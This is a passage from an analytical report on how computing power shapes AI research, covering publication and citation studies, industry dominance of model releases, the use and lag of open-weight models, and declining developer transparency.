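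Saarinen also developed an attack called HOVER through AI experiments and used it to solve a set of public code-breaking challenges. Recovering one of the keys took about six minutes on a laptop. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) describes another attack on HAWK, which Hengyi Luo produced with GPT-5.6 and little human guidance. Luo's attack was weaker than Anthropic's, but the preprint appeared 11 days before Anthropic's announcement.

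### Who gains from the new labour

One argument that computing power concentrates research is that laboratories use their best models before anyone else can. In September 2026, OpenAI said it had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations of fluid motion can break down. It used an unreleased model and 10,000 agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math’s ‘Millennium Problems’* (2026).

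Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked on the Navier–Stokes problem for almost a year, making heavy use of Claude and OpenAI's Codex. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, reports that they had a breakthrough on 15 August. OpenAI started its effort on the Millennium problems after hearing rumours on 1 September, and its agents had a proof about 88 hours after they began. A laboratory with a better model and thousands of agents could finish in days, although OpenAI already knew from the rumours that a solution might be within reach.

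Researchers who rent models from a competitor also risk exposing their unpublished work to it. The pair had put all their drafts into Codex, and Buckmaster asked OpenAI whether its model had access to those sessions or had trained on them. By Buckmaster's account, OpenAI replied that the model did not look up user data, but did not say whether it had trained on the sessions. The exchange gives outside researchers a reason to want models they can run themselves, though it doesn't show that OpenAI used the drafts. Saarinen calls for powerful open models for mathematics and cryptography, so that science can resist corporate and government control.

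The same case also supports the more hopeful reading. In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge announced a stronger solution than OpenAI's, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026). Alpöge works for Anthropic, which makes Claude, so this was only partly a success for outsiders. Saarinen's results are better evidence that a university researcher can now buy skilled work that would once have cost more in salaries than an ordinary grant could cover. The laboratories' head start matters less for work that a slightly older model can already do well enough.

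Mathematics and cryptography suit a group with few GPUs. Software can check a proof, and trying a recovered key shows whether it works, so most of the effort goes into finding the answer. In deep learning, agents can write the code and choose the experiments, but someone still has to train the models to find out whether a method works. A university that rents agents will soon have more ideas worth testing at 10²³ FLOP, and each comparison at that scale will still cost about $320,000.

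## What papers, citations and model releases show

If computing power gives a few groups a research advantage, some of that advantage should appear in public records of who publishes at the leading conferences, whose papers other researchers cite, and who releases the best models. Since 2020, several teams have counted all three. Companies dominate model releases far more than they dominate papers, partly because each record omits different things.

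### Who gained and lost after 2012

*The De-democratization of AI* (Ahmed and Wahed, 2020) is the most ambitious attempt to establish cause and effect. Ahmed and Wahed collected 171,394 papers from 57 leading computer science conferences between 2000 and 2019, and treated AlexNet's victory in the 2012 ImageNet contest as a natural experiment. Few researchers had expected GPUs to make neural networks so effective, so universities and companies had no reason to change their plans in advance. AlexNet's win transformed AI research but had little effect on fields such as software engineering.

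Ten of the 57 conferences dealt with AI. Ahmed and Wahed used the other 47 as a comparison group to estimate who would have published at those ten without the deep learning boom. Their method, generalised synthetic control, finds the mix of trends in the comparison conferences that best matches each AI conference's record before 2012, then extends that mix to 2019. The estimated effect of deep learning is the difference between this projection and the actual number of papers.

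The table gives the effects per AI conference per year. In the first count, a paper counts once for every group with at least one author on it. In the second, the authors split the credit for each paper, so their shares add up to one. The averages cover all 57 conferences and use the first count.

| Group | Average papers per conference per year | Effect, full credit | Effect, shared credit |
|---|---|---|---|
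| 46 large technology firms | 23 | +44 | +22 |
| Universities ranked 1–50 | 67 | +40 | +18 |
| Universities ranked 51–100 | 35 | +4 (not significant) | −6 |
| Universities ranked 101–200 | 32 | 0 (not significant) | −6 |
| Universities ranked 201–300 | 20 | −14 | −12 |
| Universities ranked 301–500 | 22 | −6 | −7 |

Universities ranked 51 to 200 seem to have held steady if each university on a paper gets full credit for it. If the credit is divided among the authors, every group of universities below the top 50 declined. The first method misses some of the decline because it credits a university that supplies one of eight authors with a whole paper rather than an eighth of one.

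Companies increased their publications mostly by working with universities. Deep learning added about eight papers a year per conference by companies alone and 41 by companies and universities together. Of those joint papers, 26 involved a top-50 university and four involved one ranked 301–500. Large technology firms published little more than expected at first, but by 2019 they had about 180 extra papers at each AI conference.

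Ahmed and Wahed checked their method by applying it as if the shock had hit software engineering conferences, and then as if it had come in 2009. Neither test produced an effect, so the later effect they found is probably not an artifact of the method. But they measured the effect of deep learning as a whole, which made large datasets and skilled researchers more valuable along with GPUs. Their evidence about computing power in particular comes from an analysis of the papers' vocabulary, in which large technology firms wrote more about deep learning than universities did. Better hiring could produce the same pattern. AlexNet ran on two gaming cards, so the price of hardware can hardly have kept many groups out in the first years, though the later growth of the effect fits the rise in computing costs.

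The calculation adjusts for the size of each conference, so a loss means fewer papers than expected for a conference of that size. Because AI conferences were growing, it doesn't necessarily mean fewer papers than before. The university rankings and the list of firms date from 2018, near the end of the period, so the top groups may include institutions that rose because they had done well in AI.

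Some of the inequality is older than deep learning. Over 20 years, all the historically Black colleges in the United States together had 260 papers at the ten AI conferences, 157 of them from South Carolina State University, while Microsoft had 3,302. The events of 2012 had no measurable effect on the Black colleges' output, perhaps because it was already so low. The gap existed when AI researchers used ordinary computers, so cheaper GPUs would not have removed it.

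### How large models moved to companies

In 2023 Ahmed and Wahed published an article in *Science* with Neil Thompson of MIT that covered models as well as papers. It argues that companies dominate computing power, data and skilled staff, and increasingly the results as well, according to a summary by MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy, *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research*. The share of papers at leading AI conferences with an industry author rose from 22% in 2000 to 38% in 2020. Industry's share of the ten largest models rose much more, from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021, the year before ChatGPT's release.

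The article also tracked 20 benchmarks, or standard tests of performance. Companies, alone or with universities, held the best result 62% of the time before 2017 and 91% of the time from 2020. MIT Sloan quotes Thompson as saying, "You might worry that academics would get priced out in this situation". Thompson added that the research showed this was happening.

These measures somewhat overstate how far universities had fallen behind. The benchmark figures count joint work as industry work, although a university may have supplied the idea. The model figures use the number of parameters as a stand-in for both computing power and ability, but Chinchilla outperformed Gopher with a quarter as many parameters. A count of the largest models therefore includes some that companies made larger than necessary.

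Besiroglu and colleagues ranked about 650 notable models by training compute, which avoids the problem with parameters, and studied those in the top quarter for their time. Academic laboratories made around 65% of these large models in the early 2010s but only about 10% in the early 2020s. By 2022, companies working alone made 81%. Collaborations produced about 20% of the large models since 2012. Of the 23 models with more than a billion parameters released in 2022, companies alone made 16 and universities alone made one.

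The original list included some models because many people used them, a criterion that favours companies because they have customers. Besiroglu and colleagues dropped that criterion and kept only models that had set a record, were historically important or were highly cited. The decline remained, so the inclusion of popular products does not fully explain it.

They also drew a random sample of 519 papers from the 2021 edition of NeurIPS, the largest AI conference, but could work out how much compute was used to train the model for only 109 of them. Based on the hardware reported in papers at the conference, groups with industry authors had machines about five times as powerful as those of other groups. Around 30% of industry teams had better equipment than the best-equipped academic team, but other industry teams had no more than a typical university group. The industry average therefore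 combines a few very large laboratories with many ordinary ones.

The papers Ahmed and Wahed analyzed end in 2019, and the counts of large models end in 2021 and 2022. These data show how universities fell behind in training large models, but not what researchers did once capable models were available to download or rent.

### Why four GPUs are enough for most papers

*The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* examined 34,828 papers that eight leading conferences accepted from 2022 to 2024 and identified 5,889 about foundation models. The accepted papers used a median of four GPUs. The mean was 46 because a few papers used very large clusters.

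The typical project needs so little hardware because it starts from a model that someone else trained. About 49% of the papers studied the use of finished models, 36% studied post-training, and only 13% studied pre-training. The pre-training papers reported significantly more GPUs. Meta's Llama models, which anyone can download, were the most common choice. A university group can therefore publish on large language models at the best conferences while depending on a company for the most expensive part of the work.

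The median is less certain than it looks because the language model that the researchers used to extract GPU counts found them in only 16.5% of the papers, or roughly a thousand. In a check of 312 papers, human readers found GPU counts in 172 and the model found them in only 116, so the true rate of reporting is probably higher than 16.5%.

Papers that give a GPU count often understate it. The researchers surveyed authors and could compare the answers with the published text for 140 papers. In 46% of cases the authors had used more GPUs than the paper stated, and in 15% they had used fewer. Some authors explained that the extra GPUs had gone into experiments left out of the paper. Strubell found the same kind of unreported computing in the logs of the grammar project.

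Academic papers still outnumber industrial ones by more than three to one in the study's totals, but these include 628 papers rejected by a conference or withdrawn by their authors. Even if all of those came from universities, accepted academic papers would outnumber industrial ones by almost three to one. However, the study assigned each paper to its senior author's institution, so a paper by company researchers and a university professor may count as academic. Google and Microsoft each had more papers than any university.

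Papers that used more hardware tended to have somewhat better outcomes. The number of GPUs correlated modestly with citations. Total rated speed correlated more strongly, which suggests that the quality of the chips matters as well as their number. At ICLR, a conference that publishes its rejected submissions, rejected papers had used fewer GPUs on average than accepted ones, but the two groups' GPU counts overlapped almost completely.

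### How little hardware explains about citations

Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, studied language processing in more detail, using 13,921 papers from the main programmes of three leading conferences between 2020 and 2025. For each paper that gave both the type and number of GPUs, they calculated "GPU capability" by multiplying the number of GPUs by the chip's rated speed, using the largest machine the paper reported. This measures the size of the machine but not how long it ran, so eight GPUs count the same whether they ran for an afternoon or six months.

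In each year from 2020 to 2023, the fifth of papers with the most computing capability had 84–90% of the total, but only 27–32% of the citations and 20–33% of the awards. If capability had no relation to success, these papers would be expected to get 20% of each, so they generally did better than chance.

About 14.5% of papers from groups with more hardware ranked in the top tenth by citations, compared with 9.1% of papers from groups with less. But most of the highly cited papers came from groups with less hardware.

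Well-equipped groups may also work on more popular topics or have larger teams, which these comparisons do not take into account. Chen and colleagues therefore fitted a statistical model to 2,194 papers from 2020 to 2023, controlling for year, conference, topic, team size and the number of organisations involved. Ten times the GPU capability was associated with a citation rank 3.5 percentile points higher among papers of the same year and topic. The margin of error runs from 1.3 to 5.8 points, so the link is probably real in this sample. If hardware caused the whole difference, a group that went from four GPUs to 40 of the same type could expect a typical paper to rise from the 50th percentile to between the 53rd and the 54th.

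The more revealing result is that adding GPU capability to the statistical model raised its explained variance (R²) by 0.0042. The model therefore accounted for less than half a percentage point more of the variation in citation rank. An R² of 1 means the model predicts every paper's rank exactly, and an R² of 0 means it does no better than guessing the average each time.

The correlation between citation rank and the part of GPU capability that the other factors do not explain is about 0.065, the square root of 0.0042. If two papers are alike in year, conference, topic and team, guessing that the one with more hardware has more citations would be right about 52% of the time, assuming normally distributed variation, compared with 50% by chance.

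The 3.5 points are a small average difference, while R² reflects how much papers vary around that average. A funding agency that tried to identify influential research from applicants' GPUs would do hardly better than chance. For the same reason, a group with four GPUs has little reason to think its papers will go unread.

R² depends on the range of cases in the data, and these papers cover a narrow range of computing power, so the small R² doesn't show that computing power hardly matters to research. In 2025 the median paper with usable data reported GPUs with a combined rated speed equal to that of four A100s, or about one and a quarter H100s. Fewer than 12% of papers with a known count used more than eight GPUs. The leading laboratories have around a million times the median computing power.

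Adjusting for topic may also remove part of the effect of GPU budgets on citations. A large budget lets researchers choose expensive topics such as AI agents and language modelling, which may attract more citations. The statistical model misses this benefit because it compares papers only with others on the same topic. It also leaves out projects that were never started because nobody could afford them.

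The result also depends on how citations are measured. Percentiles treat the step from the 98th to the 99th like any other, even though the top paper may have many times more citations. When Chen and colleagues modelled citation counts directly, a tenfold increase in computing capability was associated with 61% more citations. When they used a different standard ranking, from the bibliographic database OpenAlex, the difference was only 1.3 points and statistically indistinguishable from zero. The evidence is therefore consistent with hardware doing little for most papers but possibly helping a few become very influential.

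Bianchini, Geuna and Shermatov (2025), in *Scientific Discovery in the Age of AI and Supercomputing*, found a stronger association among the most cited papers. They searched more than five million publications on AI from 2000 to 2024, across 27 fields, for acknowledgements of a supercomputer. In most fields, more than 2% of the papers that combined AI with a supercomputer reached the top 1% by citations, and in biochemistry and related fields 5% did. Papers that combined the two were also about three times as likely as papers using neither to introduce a term that later researchers adopted (16% against 5%), after adjustment for authors' affiliations and earlier citations.

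About 1% of AI papers acknowledged a supercomputer in 2024. The search behind this figure found between 62% and 70% of the papers that had used one, so the real share is a little higher. Most of the recent growth came from scientists applying AI to problems in their own fields, not from people developing AI. Researchers often have to compete for time on a supercomputer, so a committee may already have selected the promising projects. Bianchini and colleagues acknowledge that able researchers and elite institutions may have adopted the machines earlier.

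Neither study can settle whether extra GPUs make research better. A stronger test would compare applicants who won a large allocation of computer time with equally good applicants who narrowly missed one.

### Why model releases give a different picture

Companies made 87 of the 95 notable models in 2025, or over 90%. Production was also concentrated within industry, with three companies making 44% of the list. Stanford HAI credits OpenAI with 19 models, Google with 12 and Alibaba with 11. Five models came from companies working with universities, and one was purely academic. Allen and Taufer note that the 2024 count included no purely academic models, so the single one in 2025 was not the result of a sudden collapse.

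Epoch AI chooses the models on its list by hand, for reasons such as a record performance, historical significance or many citations. A model that sets a record usually needs a large training run, so the list is a good measure of who can build frontier models but a poor measure of who does research. It has 95 entries for 2025, while Stanford HAI counts about 258,000 AI publications for 2024. When a company builds a record-setting model with a better training method that someone else published, the company gets the entry, even if the method took little computing power to develop.

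The two records also treat rented computing power differently. Chen and colleagues point out that a paper whose authors rent a model over the internet may depend on a great deal of remote hardware but report no GPUs. In the publication data, it appears to have needed almost no computing power. For example, a study of how a chatbot answers medical questions would count as one academic paper, while the list of models would credit only the company that paid to train the chatbot. Both records are correct, but neither shows how much the academic work relied on the company's.

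Missing hardware details also make the publication data less reliable. Chen and colleagues could measure capability for only 38.5% of their papers. Reporting has improved, from about 15% of papers in 2020 to 49% in 2025, but the groups that leave out their hardware may differ from those that state it. Chen and colleagues also checked 240 papers that did report GPUs and found that only 92 included any information about how much computing the work used, so records like these are not enough to reconstruct a paper's total computing use.

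Citation rankings leave out research that companies keep private, and OpenAI may keep a great deal private. Stanford HAI's chart of the organisations with the most papers among each year's 100 most cited includes Google, Microsoft, Tencent, Amazon and Baidu, but not OpenAI, which released more notable models in 2025 than any other organisation.

Citations also do not measure the ability to build a frontier model. Researchers cite a paper because it gave them a dataset, a test, a survey of earlier work or an idea to argue with. A university group can produce any of these with a few GPUs, and its paper may influence thousands of others. A private method for training a better model may be worth billions of dollars and receive no citations.

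The apparent contradiction therefore comes mostly from comparing different activities. It is much harder to tell how concentrated unpublished knowledge has become, because neither record contains it.

### Whether research topics have narrowed

Universities could write most of the papers and still lose influence if companies determined their topics. In *A narrowing of AI research?*, Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2020) found that the variety of topics in AI research had stagnated in the preceding years. Research involving companies was less varied than academic research but more influential, as measured by citations and collaborations. Company researchers specialised in deep learning methods that need a lot of data and computing power. They did less work on other AI methods, the social and ethical consequences of AI, and applications in areas such as health.

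Stagnation is a weaker finding than decline, but it is surprising in a field that was growing so fast, because one would normally expect many new researchers to bring new topics. Company research is both narrow and influential, which gives some reason to worry that academics follow companies' choices, though it doesn't prove that they do. Deep learning also worked better than many of its rivals, and researchers would have moved towards it even if no companies had been involved.

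Besiroglu and colleagues studied about 1.2 million papers from 2012 to 2021 across 25 subfields of machine learning. A 10% rise in words related to computing power in a subfield's abstracts was associated with a 1.7% fall in the share of papers by purely academic teams. In language modelling, the fall was 2.8%. The word list included "scale", "memory" and "days", which also have other uses, but Besiroglu and colleagues report that the general pattern holds under reasonable changes to the list. The academic share can fall because companies enter a subfield or because academics leave it, so the result does not show that academics were forced out.

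A company can also draw academics towards a topic by giving away a model. Google released the language model BERT in 2018, and the number of NeurIPS papers studying BERT and its relatives more than tripled between 2019 and 2021, to 65, or about 3% of the conference's papers. Researchers could use a useful model without having to train it, and their work gave Google a large amount of outside research on its design.

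More recent figures show a much larger shift. According to *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, at the eight conferences it covered, papers on foundation models grew from 2% of accepted papers in 2022 to 35% in 2024. At ACL, one of the main language-processing conferences, they went from 6% to 60%. The study identified these papers by terms such as "large language model" in the title or abstract, so the total includes papers that used a language model as a tool to study something else, perhaps in linguistics or cybersecurity.

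Stanford HAI, which classifies publications by subject, reports that the range of areas in AI research continued to expand in 2024. Researchers seem to be applying AI to more subjects while relying on fewer kinds of method. Relying on fewer methods is a risk because, if large language models turn out to have a weakness that only a different method could fix, fewer people will have been working on that method.

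Public funding can also narrow research, even when no company takes part. Allen and Taufer describe how universities may concentrate hiring, equipment and teaching in the few areas where national programmes offer large grants, and how academics who need grants for promotion may choose fundable projects over those they consider most important.

### The dispute over whether important work needs scale

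Academics disagree about whether important AI research now needs thousands of GPUs. The 2023 *Science* article argued that some abilities and faults appear only in very large models, so researchers who cannot build such models have little to contribute on those subjects. It also rejected the simple view that universities do basic research and companies apply it. In AI, the same model can be both a scientific advance and a product, as the Transformer was, so whoever leads in applications can also influence basic research.

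*Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) reached a different view by surveying AI researchers in the United States in 2022. The survey received 410 complete and 123 partial responses. Of the researchers asked, 90% said that specialised knowledge, talent or skills had been very or extremely important to the success of their most significant recent project, compared with 52% for large amounts of compute and 51% for unique data. If their budget doubled, 52% said they would first hire people, while about a fifth would first buy more or better computing power.

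Respondents also said they rejected or abandoned projects more often for lack of data or researchers than for lack of compute. While 43% had never rejected a project because they had too little compute, 76% had at least sometimes had to revise one for that reason in the previous two years. Gelles and colleagues concluded that a shortage of compute was the main constraint for only a small minority of researchers, chiefly those working on very large models.

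Academic and industry respondents reported similar numbers of GPU-hours for their most compute-intensive project. An hour on an old gaming card counts the same as an hour on the fastest chip, so this doesn't necessarily contradict the large gap that other studies found. Academics were more likely to say that their needs had grown faster than their access. Respondents who already used the most computing power were the most worried about the future, and academics among them were more worried than the rest.

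The survey has two weaknesses that matter for the dispute. It took place before ChatGPT's release, and the later growth of research on foundation models may have enlarged that worried minority. It also reached only people who had published at leading venues or held AI jobs, so it probably missed anyone who had left the field for lack of GPUs.

A compute shortage can also be hidden when researchers choose projects that need little compute. One respondent reported deliberately choosing projects that a lack of compute would not block, and wrote that there were "several lifetimes worth of projects" of that kind. This is good evidence that a productive career does not require a huge cluster. It also means that asking researchers whether compute stopped their projects will miss the projects they never considered. The median of four GPUs may likewise reflect what good research needs or only what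 most researchers have.

Others were less content, and one complained that reviewers often reject papers for having too few experiments when the authors lacked the computing power to run more. If reviewers do this regularly, small groups are at a disadvantage even when their ideas are sound, because reviewers expect more experiments as the richest groups can afford to run more. Accepted and rejected papers at ICLR had similar GPU use, which suggests that the effect is not large there, but a group that expects rejection may never submit.

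The two sides disagree partly because they have different questions in mind. Testing whether a new training method still works in a frontier model requires a very large experiment, while finding out why an existing model makes a certain kind of mistake may require only a few GPUs and permission to examine it. Mathematical theory may require no GPUs. Citation counts can't show whether the first kind of question is more important, because that is a judgement about what AI research is for.

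In their instructions to reviewers, the organisers of COLM, a conference on language models, ask them to remember that most researchers have no access to large-scale computing. They warn that leaving research on language models to the few laboratories that do "will stifle innovation and understanding". They accept that some results from small models will fail at larger sizes, but ask reviewers to take that risk because other results will hold.

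## Open papers, code and model weights

University groups with four GPUs can publish on large language models because the models' developers have already paid for the pre-training. How much these groups can learn from a model depends on what its developer releases. Some developers publish only a paper, many rent out access to the finished model, and a few release everything they used to build it.

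### What each kind of openness passes on

Google's Transformer paper explained the design well enough for others to build their own, but they still had to write the software and pay for the training. Releasing code gives other researchers the procedure, including the many small settings that a paper has no room for. Readers usually need the code and data to check an experiment, while they can check a proof from the paper alone. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) finds that by 2024, 94% of the papers at five AI conferences were empirical rather than theoretical.

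Releasing a model's weights, or trained parameters, gives outsiders the result of expensive training. Anyone who downloads them can run the model, examine its internal calculations or train it further for a new task. They can also keep using the same version for years, whereas a company can change or withdraw a model it rents out. But the weights don't include a list of the texts the model learned from or a record of failed experiments. Outsiders also need the data, code, settings and logs of the run to repeat the training.

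In *Open Language Models*, a lecture at Harvard, Lambert (2026) reserves the term "open source" for releases that include training data and code as well as weights. Nvidia's Nemotron models fall between open-weight and open-source because they come with much of their data but not all of it. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the information about data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. Some licences also set commercial conditions. For example, a company that sells access to Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, needs a separate agreement above $20 million in revenue, a threshold few university groups will ever reach.

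### What outsiders can do with a fully open model

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the most complete releases so far, from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). Along with models of 7 and 32 billion parameters, Ai2 published its pre-training mix of 5.9 trillion tokens, the software that cleaned the text, the training code and the logs. It also published the checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at intervals during training.

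Checkpoints let researchers study a model as it learns. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) uses about 20 checkpoints from the first trillion training tokens of each of several open models, including Olmo, to test the order in which skills emerge. *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) compares ten checkpoints of an earlier Olmo model, from 1 billion to about 4 trillion tokens, with recordings of human brain activity. As the model mastered the formal rules of language, a difference emerged in how well it predicted activity in the two halves of the brain. With only the final weights, the researchers could have measured this difference but not linked it to what the model was learning when it emerged.

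Ai2 also saves the model after each stage of post-training. Researchers can compare these versions to find out which stage introduced a behavior. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026), a study of models' responses to different varieties of a language, uses them.

The training data matter most for research on reinforcement learning. Ettinger and colleagues point out that the leading open work in this area started from models whose developers kept the pre-training data secret. If the test problems were in that data, a model may have seen the answers before the experiment began. They cite work in which training such a model with meaningless rewards raised its test scores as much as rewarding correct answers did. A university group that saw only the scores could easily credit its new method for gains that came from memorised answers. Ai2 therefore released practice problems from which it had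 removed any overlap with Olmo's earlier training data, so that researchers can tell how much the reinforcement learning itself contributed.

Few outsiders could repeat the whole training run. The 32-billion-parameter model took about 56 days on 1,024 H100s, which would cost $2.75 million at $2 per GPU-hour. The same run would take nearly 20 years on eight H100s. Ai2 also published a sample of 150 billion tokens for groups with less computing power. By the cost formula, eight H100s could train a one-billion-parameter model on the whole sample in about four days. On 30 November 2026, Ai2 announced five fully open models with 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters in *Introducing Olmicro*, meant for researchers who want to study how models learn but have only modest hardware.

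Olmo 3 also provides some evidence on whether small experiments can guide large runs. Ai2 worked out its recipe on models of 7 billion parameters or fewer, then quickly applied it to the larger model. It tested choices about data on models of at most 1 billion parameters. Where these scored close to chance, it measured the probabilities they gave to the right answers, as the Marin team does. The $2.75 million doesn't include this earlier research.

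At this size, Olmo has lost little performance by being completely open. The updated 32-billion-parameter model scored 78.1% on the 2025 AIME, compared with 70.9% for Alibaba's Qwen 3 of the same size, though Qwen leads by 67.3% to 57.5% on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. Alibaba trained Qwen on about six times as many tokens. Switzerland's Apertus, which a public consortium trained on public supercomputers, is just as open but much weaker at mathematics. In Ai2's tests, Apertus solved 36.2% of a standard set of competition problems and Olmo solved 96.2%, though Olmo had been trained in long reasoning and the version of Apertus tested was an ordinary chat model.

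Fully open models are still small compared with frontier models. Olmo's pre-training took about 10²⁴ FLOP by the rule of thumb, less than 1/400 of the estimate for Grok 4. Researchers can use Olmo to study how training data shape a model of its size, but not to study abilities that appear only in much larger models.

### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

To measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones, analysts take a score that an open model has reached and look up when a closed model first reached it. *How far behind are open models?* gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, which on 20 January 2025 passed several score thresholds that OpenAI's o1-preview had passed on 12 September 2024, a lag of 4.3 months. This method measures only past lags, so it can't predict how long open models will take to match today's best closed one.

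Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found that the best open-weight model on 3 December was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days before that date. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

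Epoch AI reduces this problem by averaging the lag over every day of a period. Using an index that combines many benchmarks, it found an average lag of four months from January to May 2026, compared with three months in its earlier estimate for January 2023 to October 2025. It uses a generous rule, counting an open model as having caught up if it beats the closed one in at least 5% of random resamplings of the benchmark results. If the open model's estimated score had to be higher than the closed one's, the lag would be six months.

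Two groups have measured how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier in cyber tasks such as finding and exploiting software flaws. In July 2026, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The estimate was four months for separate technical tasks and seven for simulated attacks with many steps. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of six to seven months in October, but for a newer model and on a different index, so the two results don't show that the gap widened again.

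| Estimate | Tests used | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| *How far behind are open models?* | 9 public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | 8 private benchmarks | 8–10 months |
| Epoch AI, January–May 2026 | Index of many benchmarks | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber tasks | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber tasks | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | Index of many benchmarks | 3 months |

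Open models lag behind closed ones by nearly twice as much on private benchmarks, whose questions are not on the web, as on public ones. This is probably because developers of open models train on public test questions, perhaps by accident, or adjust their models until the public scores improve. Developers of closed models can do the same, but they have more paying customers and may care less about benchmark rankings.

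The private figures may be too high. Testers often run Chinese models through independent hosting companies to keep their questions secret. These companies' software can make a model perform slightly worse than it should. OpenAI also funded FrontierMath, one of the private benchmarks, and has access to most of its problems, which could favour its own models. These effects could account for part of the difference, but nobody has measured how much.

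A short lag can also mean a wide gap in ability when closed models are improving fast. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that in June the open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 51 on an index of difficult benchmarks. A closed model had reached that level only 3.4 months earlier, but by June the best closed model scored 60. These comparisons leave out models that companies keep for themselves, such as the one OpenAI used on the Navier–Stokes problem.

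A delay of several months hardly matters for much academic work. A linguist studying how models represent grammar, for example, can use last year's model. The delay does matter for research on whether the newest models behave dangerously, because an older open model may not behave the same way.

### How much research rests on open weights

Dunivin (2026), in *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, searched 21 million full-text articles and identified 157,446 papers from January 2023 to June 2026 that used or studied a language model. The software that separated use from passing mentions was right about nine times out of ten. In the first half of 2026, 44.0% of the papers that used a single model family chose an open-weight one, while 87.2% of those that used several families included at least one open-weight family. Overall, about 72% of the papers used open weights. Papers with several families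 often compare models, however, so some may have included an open model only for comparison.

OpenAI's GPT models appeared in 80.9% of the single-family papers in 2023 but only 44.2% in 2026. Qwen gained much of that share and made up half of the open-weight choices in those papers. Dunivin warns against reading this as a turn towards open science. In 2026, 37.1% of single-family papers with a Chinese institution used a Chinese open-weight model, compared with 9.2% of papers with no visible link to China, after adjustment for other differences. Cost, language and local habit may explain the choice as well as a wish for openness does.

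Software engineering research has a similar divide. *Early Reflections on How Large Language Models are Reshaping Software Engineering Research* (2026) reports that, among papers on language models, 34.7% of those written entirely at American institutions used only commercial models, compared with 9.9% of those written entirely at Chinese institutions.

Open weights spread the ability to use and adapt models much further than the knowledge of how to make them. Most of the questions that weights alone can't answer are about pre-training. If Qwen is good at mathematics, an outsider cannot tell whether Alibaba found a better training method or gave the model more practice problems. Outsiders also cannot resume training from an early checkpoint with different data to see what would change. The developer's failed experiments stay secret too, and they may be the most useful information for someone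 planning the next model.

### Whether companies will keep releasing weights

Most of the strong open-weight models come from companies with large budgets, which can stop releasing them at any time. Universities that build their research around these models have no say in that decision. Some companies have already held back their best models. According to Epoch AI's list of models, Meta, which had made Llama the standard choice for academic research, offered its Muse Spark only as a paid service in April 2026. Alibaba did the same with Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus, while other Qwen models remained free to download.

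But other companies have kept taking their place. Lambert's timeline of important open-weight releases lists only Meta and the French company Mistral in 2023, but DeepSeek, Alibaba, MiniMax, Moonshot, Z.ai and OpenAI in 2025. By October 2026 Meta had also offered a version called Muse Spark Open, and Amazon released Ergo's weights on 1 December. Researchers have also switched quickly between suppliers. Among papers that used several model families, the share that included Llama fell from 58.7% in 2024 to 41.3% in 2026, when 62.1% included Qwen.

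One reason companies might keep releasing models openly, according to Lambert, is that a firm can profit by lowering the price of whatever its customers use with its own product. Amazon, for instance, rents out the chips on which people run models. This incentive doesn't depend on goodwill, but it could disappear if selling access to the model became more profitable than selling what goes with it.

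The record of new releases is good evidence that open models would keep appearing if one company stopped releasing them, but weaker evidence that they would if many companies stopped at once, as they might after a new law or a jump in training costs. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. After a ban, people could still use the copies they had already downloaded, but after a year or two those would be poor substitutes for current models. Ai2 and the Swiss consortium could keep releasing models without a commercial reason to, though their training runs so far have been much smaller.

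### What closed developers disclose

Companies earn a point on the Foundation Model Transparency Index for each of 100 kinds of information they disclose, such as the size of the training data. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025 (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025).

The scores before and after the fall are not directly comparable, because only nine of the 100 criteria stayed the same. Another 55 were new, and the team deliberately made some of the others stricter. It also added companies, including xAI, which scored 14. Meta lost 29 points and OpenAI lost 14, but nobody can say how many of those points they would have kept under the old criteria.

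Other evidence suggests that disclosure did decline. The number of companies willing to prepare their own report for the index fell from 14 to seven. Among the six companies that appeared in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI ranked first and second in 2023 but last and second-to-last in 2025. A change of criteria that applies to every company explains lower scores more easily than a reversal in rank. AI21 Labs, one of the highest scorers, published its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025.

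Companies disclose least about the resources most relevant to this report. On a 100-point transparency index, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each earned at most three of the 34 points for data, computing power, methods and costs. Releasing model weights does not guarantee more openness about the rest. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, which release weights, averaged 30 points overall, while IBM and AI21 Labs, which also do so, averaged 81. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* attributes such differences mainly to how much each company chooses to prioritise transparency.

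Only IBM and Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, disclosed what their models cost to build. IBM reported a total of $10 million for an eight-billion-parameter model, of which $2 million, or 20%, went to the final pre-training run. Writer reported spending $7–8 million, and Wan and colleagues interpret about 80% of that as computing for the final run. Two modest models are not enough to establish how frontier developers divide their budgets, but the difference between them is a reason not to assume that OpenAI's pattern holds everywhere.

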